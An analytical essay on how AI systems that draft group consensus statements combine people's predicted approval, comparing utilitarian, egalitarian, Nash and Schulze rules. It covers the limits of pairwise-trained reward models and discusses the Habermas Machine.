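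The rules can also agree when a question is divisive. The smoking ban split its group three to one, yet every rule ranked the same statement first. The measure of divisiveness depends on people's reactions to the bare position, but someone who mildly opposes lowering the speed limit may be content with a statement that calls most limits acceptable and asks for stricter enforcement near schools. By softening the position, the generator may remove much of the conflict before any rule is applied.

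### Sixteen drafts from one generator

One model wrote all sixteen drafts from the same opinions, so the drafts may have been very similar. The system chose each word by nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.8, which draws only from the most likely words that together make up 80% of the probability, so it rarely produced unusual continuations. If all sixteen drafts proposed slower traffic near schools and differed only in wording, every welfare function would select a draft that proposed it.

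The team had foreseen this problem and ignored agreement when they picked the fine-tuning examples, in order to keep a variety of positions. However, they suspected that raters might use "quality" to express agreement, and the filter relied on the mean quality rating. The generator may therefore have learned to write what pleases the average rater before any welfare function was applied. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that training a generator on one fixed weighting of several objectives improves its results under that weighting, but leaves worse options for anyone who later wants to apply a different one.

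The appendix doesn't report how often the three rules would select the same draft, which would be one easy way to measure how alike the drafts were. It also doesn't specify whether the rules chose from the same sixteen drafts. If they did, identical choices would have produced ties, which the win rates ignore. If each rule had its own batch, random differences between batches would have added noise to every comparison.

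Judging a rule by its choice from a small set of statements has a deeper problem. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a language model can produce a practically infinite number of statements, and that nobody has properly defined what it means for a voting rule to find common ground among them. They propose a standard called the proportional veto core. Roughly, a fifth of the population can veto a statement if all of them prefer more than four fifths of the possible statements to it. The driver, as one of five, could block the texts he likes least, whether or not the generator had written a better one. They give a sampling procedure that finds an acceptable statement with high probability. They tested it against other voting rules and language-model methods on synthetic preferences, but did not have people rate the statements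 it chose.

### Good writing lifts every score

People presumably prefer a clear and sensible statement to a muddled one whatever their views, so a difference in writing quality raises or lowers all five scores together. Some evidence of this is that the reranked statements received more "excellent" ratings for quality than the others. Bakker and colleagues accept that these statements may simply have been better written.

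Adding a shared component to the earlier calculation makes each score the sum of a quality that everyone perceives alike and an individual taste. If both vary equally across candidates, the utilitarian rule achieves over 90% of the improvement in the lowest score that the egalitarian rule could. If the shared component is larger, the gap between the two rules nearly disappears.

Leaving out a person's opinion lowered that person's agreement but barely affected their quality ratings (a difference of 0.10, with an interval that includes zero). Agreement therefore depended on more than the quality of the writing, and it had a small individual component that the welfare functions could use.

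### Prediction error

All the calculations so far use the true scores. The actual system had only predicted scores, and the same prediction errors distort one rule's ranking more than another's.

If each of the five predictions is the true score plus an independent normal error with variance σ², averaging cancels much of the error, and the mean has an error variance of 0.20σ². If all five true scores are also equal, the predicted minimum is the true score plus the lowest of the five errors, which has an average of −1.16σ and a variance of 0.45σ². In this case, the egalitarian rule uses a number that is too low on average and has more than twice the error variance of the mean.

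The low average distorts the ranking because it affects even-handed candidates most. Everyone gives the neighbours' candidate C a 4, so an error in any of the five predictions can lower the minimum. Four people give B a 6 and the driver gives it a 3, so only an error about the driver is likely to matter, and such errors average out to roughly zero. With σ equal to one point on the seven-point scale, the predicted minimum averages 2.84 for C and 2.97 for B. The egalitarian rule therefore gives B the higher score on average, although the true minimums are 4 for C and 3 for B.

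In this example, the egalitarian rule correctly ranks C above B only 45% of the time, worse than chance, even though their minimums differ by a full point. The utilitarian rule correctly ranks A above B 74% of the time, with a difference of only 0.4 points between their means. The egalitarian rule is about as reliable (76%) only when the typical error falls to half a point.

The Nash rule lies between the two. It uses every prediction, so errors partly cancel, but a small error on the driver's 3 counts twice as much as the same error on a neighbour's 6.

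Unlike the other explanations, prediction error also explains the one result that went the wrong way. Suppose candidates differ only in a quality that everyone perceives alike. The true mean and the true minimum are then equal, so both rules estimate the same number, but the minimum is a noisier estimate. If the variance of quality across candidates is a quarter of σ², choosing by the mean gains about a quarter more than choosing by the minimum, on both the egalitarian and the utilitarian measures. The experiment found this pattern, though it may have been a fluke for the reasons given above.

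Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model overrates a draft by the same amount for everyone, the mean and the minimum shift equally. Systematic error about one kind of person would cause other problems. The size of σ is also unknown, because Bakker and colleagues report how often the reward model picked the preferred candidate from a pair, but not how far its scores were from people's ratings.

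Comparing the predicted minimums of the egalitarian and utilitarian choices would separate the explanations. The egalitarian choice is, by definition, the draft with the highest minimum predicted by the reward model. If that minimum was well above the utilitarian choice's but people's ratings showed no such gap, the predictions were wrong. If the predicted gap was already tiny, the cause was the drafts or the lack of conflict. The team had the numbers for this comparison but did not publish them. I suspect that the drafts differed only slightly and that the reward model was too imprecise to find those differences.

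### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports large differences, but it used another method and no human raters. It trained the language model itself to serve the worst-off group, instead of selecting among finished texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, a reward model learns from people's choices between replies, and a language model then learns to write replies that earn high rewards. Usually a single reward model learns from everybody's choices. The paper shows that this model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their share of the data. It also derives a lower limit on the model's error for a minority group, and this limit rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

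Their method first sorts users into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats the assignment and retraining. With two groups of simulated users, every user was in the right group after the fourth round. The method then trains the language model by finding, at each step, the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

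In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. A sentiment classifier and a length count stood in for people. When trained with a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With the maximin method, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so serving the minority didn't require giving up much of what the majority wanted.

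The larger test used preferences that do conflict. GPT-4 played the users, with instructions such as to prefer answers that a primary school pupil could understand, or answers that only a doctoral student in the field could. The team trained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 judged, from each group's point of view, the trained model's answers to 50 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the original model, first for group A and then for group B. In the last column, group A had ten times as many users as group B.

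| What A and B prefer | Maximin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

When group B was a small minority, training with one reward model made the answers worse for that group than no training. The reward model itself caused this. On the simple and expert preferences, with a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one, it correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is below chance. The maximin method served both groups and made the answers almost no worse for the majority.

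However, these figures don't isolate the effect of the egalitarian rule, because the baseline is one reward model trained on pooled choices. A utilitarian system could also keep two reward models and maximise their mean, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not train one. The maximin method also seems to have learned from evenly mixed groups, which makes the middle column the fairer comparison. Its advantage for group B is 8, 2 and 3 points in that column, against 15, 10 and 11 points in the last. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on a single win rate is about 14 points, so any support for the method comes from the consistency across the three pairs. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds, in a controlled experiment, that separating the reward learning narrows the gaps between groups, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from not blending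 the groups.

### A direct comparison

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) held the group reward models fixed and changed only the rule for combining their scores. They trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. The data came from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, with 2,554 questions and one simulated group per country. A separate reward model for each country scored the answers. The team then combined the scores using the mean, the minimum, the maximum, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries where the model has done badly so far.

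Many of the results are nearly identical. In one set of runs, the model predicted the share of people choosing each answer, and its reward was the similarity between the predicted and target shares. Under all four rules, the average distance from the target was 0.05 and the distance for the worst-served country was 0.06. When the model ranked the answers instead, the rules differed more, but not in the way you would expect from their names. The table below shows the score for the worst-served country under each training reward. The score is higher when answers are in their correct places, and the top ones count most.

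| Training reward | Adaptive | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall (order of pairs) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Borda (weighted places) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Binary (all or nothing) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The minimum rule never did best for the worst-served country. In two of the table's three rows it did worse than the mean, much as in the 2022 experiment. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule and say its worst-country score is about 0.61 under the Borda reward, but their table gives 0.61 as its average over countries and 0.45 as its worst-country score. The table gives no margins of error, so the differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. They also concede that the survey data may be "relatively conducive to cross-group alignment."

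A worst-group score can also hide conflict. *APPA* (2026), which trains with a similar adaptive rule, averages each group's score over all test questions before taking the minimum. A country that scores badly on immigration and well on everything else may therefore never appear as the worst-served. An evaluation of group statements has to take the minimum separately for each question, because members share a single text on a single question.

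Training for the minimum also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) criticises the maximin method as unstable, because the competing objectives pull the training in different directions, and as computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models and a new round of reinforcement learning. Reranking avoids both problems, but it can only choose among the drafts it receives.

### When the choice of rule can matter

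For the choice of welfare function to matter, the members' interests have to conflict unevenly over the options on offer. The best evidence for this from people comes from a user study of recommender systems. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) compared several rules for making recommendations to groups, including one version in which a language model picked the rule to suit the group. Across all groups, the rule had no overall effect on how fair people found the recommendations, but its effect depended significantly on how the group was composed (F = 5.18, p < 0.001). In groups with a minority, people were more satisfied when the language model picked the rule than when the recommendations always followed the majority. An experiment that averages over all kinds of groups, as the 2022 test did, can therefore find no difference even though the rule matters for some of them.

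Simple games show that welfare functions rank outcomes differently when one side's gain is the other's loss and the totals are close. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models act in two-player games, reports only the sum of payoffs because the sum, the minimum and the product "largely agree" on the best outcome. The exception is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve, but if only one swerves, he gets 2 and the other gets 4. The sum is 6 either way, so the utilitarian rule ranks the two outcomes equally, while the minimum and the product are higher when both swerve.

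The menu must also contain candidates that suit different rules. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that the best policy can be highly sensitive to the choice of welfare function. For decision problems in general, it computes small portfolios of policies such that, for every level of inequality aversion from utilitarian to egalitarian, some policy in the portfolio is close to the best. The same idea can be used to test sixteen drafts. If a single draft is close to the best at every α, the group can stop arguing about the rule. If not, a wider search may be worthwhile, such as the word-by-word search for an egalitarian statement in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*.

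Finally, the scores must contain the information the rule uses. The minimum requires an accurate prediction for whoever is worst off, and a low score dominates the product only when it is near zero. *GTAlign* (2025), which balances the user's welfare against the model's, adopts the geometric mean partly because it is zero whenever either side's welfare is zero, but ratings from 1 to 7 never reach zero. Both rules also depend on how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that if each person only picks the better of two texts, a population that hardly cares produces the same data as one split evenly between two camps with strong preferences. Even with unlimited data of this kind, an egalitarian could not tell which text to prefer.

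## What a learned approval score measures

A 4 on the neighbours' scale means indifference, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no equivalent point on its scale. Bakker and colleagues turned their participants' ratings into pairs before training, so someone who rates two statements 7 and 4 supplies the same training example as someone who rates them 4 and 1. The example records which statement each person preferred, but not that the first person likes one of the statements and the second dislikes one.

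### The missing zero

The formula behind the 2022 reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a question q, a person's opinion o and two statements x and y, the probability that the person prefers x is

P = σ(r(q, o, x) − r(q, o, y)).

Now add a constant c(q, o) to all of this person's scores on this question. It appears in both terms and cancels:

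[r(q, o, x) + c(q, o)] − [r(q, o, y) + c(q, o)] = r(q, o, x) − r(q, o, y).

Adding a constant to all of one person's scores on a question changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. Each pair comes from one person answering one question, so the constant can't be recovered from the pairs, however many are collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

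The constant does no harm when a reward model only compares replies to the same prompt, as it does for an ordinary chatbot. A group decision combines the scores of several people, and each person may have a different constant. Suppose training happened to leave the driver's scores 4 points higher than before:

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | **6.6** | **12,005** | 5 |
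| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.2 | 9,072 | **6** |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 8 | 4.8 | 2,048 | 4 |

The driver still prefers B to A by two points and C to B by one, so the model fits his choices exactly as well as before. The utilitarian choice is still A, but the egalitarian choice changes from C to B and the Nash choice from B to A.

The egalitarian rule picks C if the constant added to the driver's scores is below 1, B if it is between 1 and 5, and A if it is above 5. The Nash rule switches from B to A at about 1.35. At the extremes, the egalitarian rule no longer protects whoever is worst off. If the driver's constant is far below everyone else's, he always appears least satisfied, so the rule picks his favourite. If it is far above, his scores never affect the choice.

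*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proves that a system can learn separate rewards for several parties at the same statistical rate whether it then applies the Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian rule. It concludes that the choice of rule hardly affects how difficult the learning is. For the Nash and egalitarian rules, such a guarantee requires a convention for setting the zero point of each party's reward, because comparisons alone cannot determine it.

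### A unit that depends on consistency

The Bradley–Terry formula fixes a unit for the scores. A gap of 1 between two scores means the person prefers the higher-scoring statement 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. This unit measures how predictable the person's choices are, which is not quite the same as how strongly they feel.

Suppose two people prefer one statement to another by the same amount, d. Each person's ratings contain random noise of size s, so they pick the statement they prefer with probability σ(d/s). The model learns d/s. If d is 2 and the noise is 1 for one person and 2 for the other, their score gaps are 2 and 1. The person with less noise then counts twice as much in the utilitarian sum, although both people care equally. In the neighbours' case, the utilitarian choice would move from A to B if the driver's unit were more than twice as large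 as the others', and to C if it were more than eight times as large.

The reward model also predicts from a paragraph, and people with different preferences could have written the same paragraph. If 73% of the people who write a certain opinion prefer B to A, the model learns to score B 1 point higher than A, even if every one of them is quite certain. A person who writes something vague will therefore tend to get similar scores for all candidates, and so have little influence under the utilitarian rule. If the model cannot predict their preferences at all, their scores are equal for every candidate and do not affect the decision.

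*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the usual training keeps only the score and drops the variation in people's evaluations. It suggests that a learned variance term might help, but comparisons alone probably could not support one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters who pay limited attention and fall back on defaults, such as a liking for concise answers. It finds that without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and default fit the same choices. Repeat ratings would help to separate inconsistency from strength of feeling. Bakker and colleagues used them to exclude inconsistent raters, which probably made the score's units more similar across the remaining participants. But they also dropped pairs rated one point apart, leaving only the clearer choices, so the model may have learned larger gaps than people's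 full set of ratings would justify.

### What each rule has to compare

Economists faced the same difficulty with utility. Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that uses only individual rankings and satisfies a few seemingly mild conditions must let one person's preferences decide everything. In 1970 Amartya Sen generalised Arrow's framework so that a rule could also use numerical welfare, and asked which facts about the numbers are real and which are accidents of measurement. A change that affects only the numbers, such as a switch from centimetres to inches, should not change the group's choice.

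The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. A level comparison asks whether one person is better off than another. A unit comparison asks how large one person's gain is relative to another's. A zero comparison asks whether a person is above or below some fixed point. The three welfare rules need different ones:

| Rule | What has to be meaningful | What can change without affecting the choice |
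|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A common unit, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss | A different constant added to each person's scores |
| Egalitarian | Common levels, so that it is clear who is worst off | Any stretching of the scale that is the same for everyone and preserves order |
| Nash | A zero for each person, but no common unit | A different positive multiple applied to each person's scores |

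*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) considers rules that can rank three or more options whatever the scores are. Like Moulin's functions, the rules must satisfy monotonicity and symmetry. They must also rank any two options using only people's scores for those two. The utilitarian rule is the only one left if the ranking must also stay the same when each person's scores shift by a separate constant, or when everyone's scores are multiplied by the same positive factor. The 2022 reward model is very close to this case. If its units are comparable between people, there is a good argument for the utilitarian rule, but using the other two would require more information. If the units aren't comparable either, Arrow's result applies again, and the only rule left is to let one person dictate the ranking.

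Leximin, the refined version of the egalitarian rule, follows from nearly the same conditions. D'Aspremont and Gevers replace the assumption about units with one about levels, and add independence of unconcerned agents and a requirement that the rule not always favor the best-off.

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a shared zero does not help the Nash rule if that zero can move and each person's unit can change independently. In the neighbours' case, if we add 8 to everyone's scores, double the driver's, subtract 8 from everyone's, and halve the driver's, the other four neighbours' scores return to their original values, but the driver's 1, 3 and 4 become 5, 7 and 8. So if neither a common shift nor an individual change of unit means anything, an individual shift means nothing either, and a rule has no comparison between people left to use.

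The Nash rule needs a fixed zero. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) supplies one by assuming an "origin", an alternative that is among the worst possible states for everyone, and measuring each person's welfare from it. This would also work with a learned score, because the constant cancels in the difference r(q, o, x) − r(q, o, origin). However, it is hard to find a text to serve as the origin. If the neighbours used the bland statement C, the driver would be 3 points below it at A and 1 point below it at B, and the product would no longer make sense for either. A statement that everyone rejects, such as a line of gibberish, would avoid this problem, but it is unclear why five people's views on traffic should be measured relative to their dislike of gibberish.

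The rest of the α family requires even more. Rules with α between 0 and 1 need a common unit and a fixed zero, and List (2013), in *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, adds that all scores must be positive. If levels and units are comparable but the zero can still shift for everyone together, a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers leaves only leximin and utilitarian-type rules, given conditions like those above. The compromises in the middle of the family, which look attractive for a divided group, rely most on the part of the score that pairwise training does not determine.

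*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up users' utilities when training language models on human feedback. But expected-utility theory doesn't fix the unit of each person's utility, so the theorem doesn't determine how many units of one person's utility equal one unit of another's. Averaging several reward models wouldn't determine this either. The economist Kevin Roberts studied the case in which there are several opinions about each person's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, convincing results in that case require welfare to be comparable across opinions as well as across people.

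### Logarithms and negative scores

Whether a rule counts as utilitarian or Nash depends on the form of the scores that go into it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ) = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ.

Applying the utilitarian rule to log scores gives the same ranking as applying the Nash rule to raw scores. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the candidate with the highest product also has the highest sum of logs. For the neighbours' original scores, the sums of natural logs are 7.78 for A, 8.27 for B and 6.93 for C, so B wins, as it did under the Nash rule.

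This matters for the 2022 system because its reward model ends in a linear layer that can return any number, including a negative one. Bakker and colleagues assume that people's scores are comparable, but do not say how they made the scores positive for the Nash rule. Every selection of statements for participants to rate during training also needed positive scores, because it used a value of α drawn from a log-normal distribution, which never returns zero.

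When scores are negative, a lower score can raise the product. If two people in a group of five score a statement −3 and the other three score it 1, the product is 9, while a statement that all five score at 1 has a product of 1.

There are several ways to make the scores positive, and they are not equivalent. Adding a constant to everyone's scores changes how much the Nash rule protects dissenters. Exponentiating the scores makes the Nash rule always choose the utilitarian option, because the product of the exponentials is e raised to the sum of the scores. This method looks more natural than adding a constant, since the Bradley–Terry model in its original form gives each option a positive strength equal to e^r. If the team used it, the Nash and utilitarian versions in their experiment were the same rule.

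### Predicting ratings or approval

The most direct remedy is to train on the ratings themselves. A common statistical model for ordered answers sets thresholds θ₁ to θ₆ between the seven points of the scale and predicts

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(θₖ − r).

Adding 4 to the driver's r now changes his predicted ratings, and the loss rises if the predictions get worse. The thresholds provide the missing zero point only because everyone shares them. If each person had their own, adding the same amount to a person's thresholds and scores would leave the predictions unchanged. The remedy therefore assumes that people use the words on the scale in the same way, and someone who never strongly agrees with anything will look harder to please than they are.

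Averaging or summing the predicted ratings also assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. Bakker and colleagues analysed their results with an ordinal regression, which does not make this assumption.

The egalitarian rule needs the whole predicted distribution, because the lowest of five expected ratings can be much higher than the expected value of the lowest rating. Suppose each of five people is equally likely to give a statement a 2 or a 6, independently of the others. Every expected rating is 4, but the chance that at least one person gives a 2 is 31 in 32, and the lowest rating averages 2.125. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a probabilistic approach to reward and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case under particular assumptions about the distributions.

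A simpler target is the probability that a person will approve of a statement, for instance by at least somewhat agreeing with it. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of people who approve. The product is the chance that everyone approves, if their reactions are independent. The minimum is the chance that the person least likely to approve does so. Suppose each of the four neighbours would approve of A with probability 0.95, B with 0.85 and C with 0.45, while the driver would approve of A with probability 0.05, B with 0.30 and C with 0.45. Then A has the highest expected number of approvals (3.85), B has the highest chance of unanimity (16%), and C has the highest minimum (0.45).

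Scoring a statement by the probability that a person approves of it discards the difference between mild and strong approval, which may be acceptable if the group only needs to know who would sign. It also requires calibration, meaning that about 30% of the cases in which the model predicts 0.3 should turn out to be approvals. Applying the function σ to a Bradley–Terry score does not produce such a probability, because the result depends on the score's unknown constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration layer for uses that need real probabilities. But a single correction for everyone can be accurate on average while misjudging the people who matter most. If the model predicts 0.6 for everybody, and the true rate is 0.3 among the fifth of people who drive for a living and 0.675 among the rest, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but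 overestimates drivers' approval by a factor of two.

### Normalising and ranking

Another approach keeps the pairwise model and rescales each person's scores to a common range, for example by setting their least preferred candidate to 0 and their favourite to 1. This removes both the unknown constant and the individual unit. The four neighbours' scores for A, B and C become 1, ⅔ and 0, and the driver's become 0, ⅔ and 1. The utilitarian rule still selects A, and the Nash and egalitarian rules both select B.

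There is a philosophical case for this rescaling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if welfare consists in getting what one wants, one might treat everyone's most preferred outcome as the same level of welfare, and do the same for everyone's least preferred. But the sixteen drafts a system writes do not include the best and worst outcomes a person can imagine. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, would raise the limit on main roads, and the driver gives it a 7 while the other four give it a 1. The rescaled scores for B become ⅚ for each of the four and ⅓ for the driver, and everyone's score for C becomes ½. The egalitarian choice moves from B to C, although nobody's opinion of either has changed and D has no chance of winning.

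Normalising also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If one member sees little difference between the drafts, stretching their scores to the full range makes small prediction errors look like strong preferences. A gentler technique, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its fixes for reward models, subtracts a running mean from the scores. If the mean covers many people, subtracting it shifts all their scores together and leaves the differences between their constants unchanged.

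*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes that people give feedback as probability vectors, which are lists of probabilities that add up to one. The system pools these vectors directly, without learning a reward function for each person. Everyone has the same total to distribute across the options, but assigning probabilities takes more effort than choosing between two texts, and the result still depends on which options are included.

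The most cautious remedy is to use only the order of each person's scores, as the Habermas Machine does. Ranks need neither a zero nor a unit, and they stay the same under any procedure that preserves the order of a person's scores. But they discard how far apart those scores are. The four neighbours rank A above B above C, and the driver ranks them in reverse. The ranks would be the same if the four had scored A, B and C at 7, 6.9 and 1, and the driver had scored them at 1, 6.9 and 7. B would then be an excellent compromise, because everyone would score it almost as high as their favourite.

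Still, there is a strong argument that this information was never usable. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if scores can't be compared between people, and the choice between two candidates may depend only on the scores for those two, then numerical scores allow no voting rules that ranks don't. A gap between two scores can only be called large relative to another gap, which requires a third candidate or another person. So someone who distrusts every comparison between people loses nothing by switching to ranks, unless they are willing to let other candidates influence the choice, as normalising does. However, Arrow's theorem applies to ranks, so any ranked voting rule they choose must violate at least one of its conditions.

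### One network for everybody

A defender of the 2022 system could reply that all this is true of the formula but not of the trained model. One network with one output layer scores everyone, reading each person's opinion as text, so the system doesn't fit a separate scale for each person. To give the driver an extra 4 points, the network would have to compute them from what he wrote, and nothing in training encourages that. It is more likely to fit the data by learning how well a statement agrees with an opinion and applying that to everyone. If a person disagreed with every draft, the network would then predict low scores for all of them, as the egalitarian rule requires.

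The reply is partly persuasive, but theory does not settle the matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing statistical results on deep neural network regression do not directly apply to a Bradley–Terry reward model, partly because it passes both options through a single network. The 2022 test of the three rules offers a little indirect support. If the constants had varied very widely, the egalitarian rule would in effect have picked one member's favourite. With sixteen candidates and unrelated tastes that vary by s, as in the earlier calculation, this would raise the expected lowest score by only about 0.13s, compared with 0.79s for the utilitarian rule, and would raise the mean by less than half as much as the utilitarian rule would. Differences that large should have been visible on both measures, but the utilitarian rule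 was ahead only on the lowest rating. However, if the drafts were nearly identical, no rule could have done much harm.

But a shared network only makes sensible constants likely, and training cannot correct a bad one because the constants do not affect the loss. Two neighbours who write nearly the same paragraph will get nearly the same constant. The driver's paragraph is unlike theirs, so his constant could be quite different, and the egalitarian and Nash rules depend most on his score.

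Accuracy on pairs cannot settle the question, because each person's constant cancels there too. A better test would check whether, when two people rate the same statement differently, the model gives a higher score to the person who liked it more. The ratings that Bakker and colleagues collected would be enough to run this test and to train a model on such pairs. That training would tie people's constants together, assuming that a 6 from one person means more approval than a 3 from another.

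## The Habermas Machine: predicted rankings and a simulated election

In 2024, much of the same DeepMind team published a successor to the 2022 system that replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Like its predecessor, the machine drafts sixteen candidate statements and predicts how much each group member would agree with each one. It then uses the predictions only to rank the drafts for each member, and counts the rankings as votes.

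In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, several of the same researchers explain the change. They write that a welfare function relies on the "questionable assumption" that the strength of one person's preference can be compared directly with another's, and that it may favor participants who exaggerate their likes and dislikes.

### From private opinions to a revised statement

Groups of about five people discussed three questions in an hour. For each question, everyone first wrote an opinion in private, averaging 65 words. The machine then returned several statements, usually four according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials. Each of the four had won a separate simulated election among sixteen drafts, so a group of five needed 320 predictions, one per member for each draft. The members rated and ranked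 the four statements, and the same voting rule, now applied to real rankings, determined the winner.

Each member then wrote a critique of the winning statement, again in private. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements by the same process. The members ranked these too, then chose between the initial winner and the revised winner.

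The members never talked to each other. Professional mediators call this format a caucus, where the mediator meets each side separately and carries proposals back and forth.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences, while some other systems ask for them directly. The real vote only partly corrects for this, because people see four of the 64 drafts and can't choose one that the group would have loved but the reward model ranked badly.

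Both of the machine's models are again versions of Chinchilla. The generator still has 70 billion parameters, but the reward model now has 1.4 billion. The team trained them on data from 2,473 participants in 578 groups. As in 2022, they turned people's preferences into pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. They also trained the reward model to classify statements by whether people had rated their quality high or low. In the second round, the reward model's input includes a member's critique as well as the opinion.

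### Counting the rankings

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which starts by comparing the statements two at a time. The statement that more people rank higher wins the pair. In the speed limit example, four of the neighbours rank A above B above C, and the driver ranks them the other way round. So A beats both B and C by 4 to 1. A statement that wins all its pairs wins the election, so A wins, as it did under the utilitarian rule.

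The driver has less influence under the Schulze method than under the utilitarian rule, which uses the mean. The other four prefer A to B by four points in total, so under the utilitarian rule B would win if the driver preferred it by more than four. Under the Schulze method, A beats B 4 to 1 however strongly he prefers B.

Sometimes no statement wins all its pairs. Suppose the neighbours get four drafts that each lead with a different measure: a lower limit (P), speed humps (Q), cameras (R) and a pedestrian crossing (S). They rank them as follows:

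| Neighbour | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | P, Q, R, S |
| 3 | Q, R, S, P |
| 4 | R, S, P, Q |
| 5 | S, P, Q, R |

P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats S, each by 4 to 1, but S beats P by 3 to 2. The majority's preferences run in a circle. (P also beats R, and Q beats S, both by 3 to 2.)

The Schulze method resolves the circle by looking at chains of victories. A chain leads from one statement to another through a series of wins, and it is only as strong as its weakest win. The strongest chain from P to S is P–Q–R–S, in which every win has four votes behind it, so its strength is 4. The strongest chain from S to P is the direct win, with a strength of 3. P therefore ranks above S, even though S beats P head to head. The same comparison for P's other rivals gives:

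| Rival | Strongest chain from P | Strength | Strongest chain back to P | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | P–Q | 4 | Q–R–S–P | 3 |
| R | P–Q–R | 4 | R–S–P | 3 |
| S | P–Q–R–S | 4 | S–P | 3 |

P comes out ahead of all three and wins. In effect the method has overruled the narrowest majority in the circle.

An older rule, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the candidate whose worst defeat is the mildest. It would also choose P. Schulze (2019) reports in *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method* that this rule was popular for a long time because it overrules few voters, but that theorists have since criticised it, partly because it can elect a candidate from outside the leading group.

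Small groups run into ties. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh note in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that the method has a single winner when all the margins of victory are different. Five people who rank everything can only produce margins of 1, 3 or 5, and four statements make six pairs, so some margins must repeat. With three statements, five people always produce a tie if the majority's preferences run in a circle, because the three victories can at best have 4, 3 and 3 votes behind them, and then two statements have equally strong chains to each other. This should be uncommon, since a circle would appear about 7% of the time if five people ranked three statements at random, though circles become more frequent with more statements.

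*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) has a chapter on breaking ties, and the procedure can use randomly chosen ballots. In a group of five, one member's ranking may therefore break the tie.

### Near-duplicate drafts

The article justifies choosing a rule of this kind by its independence of clones, a property "ensuring that very similar candidate statements do not split the vote". According to the LessWrong explainer, the supplementary materials also cite the rule's robustness to strategic voting.

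Vote-splitting is easiest to see when people vote only for their favourite. Suppose two neighbours want 20 mph on every road and three want it only near schools and shops, but the generator has written three slightly different versions of the second position. If each of the three picks a different version, the every-road statement wins by 2 votes to 1, 1 and 1, even though three of the five people prefer any of the other statements. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, so the every-road statement loses to each version by 3 to 2, and one of those versions wins.

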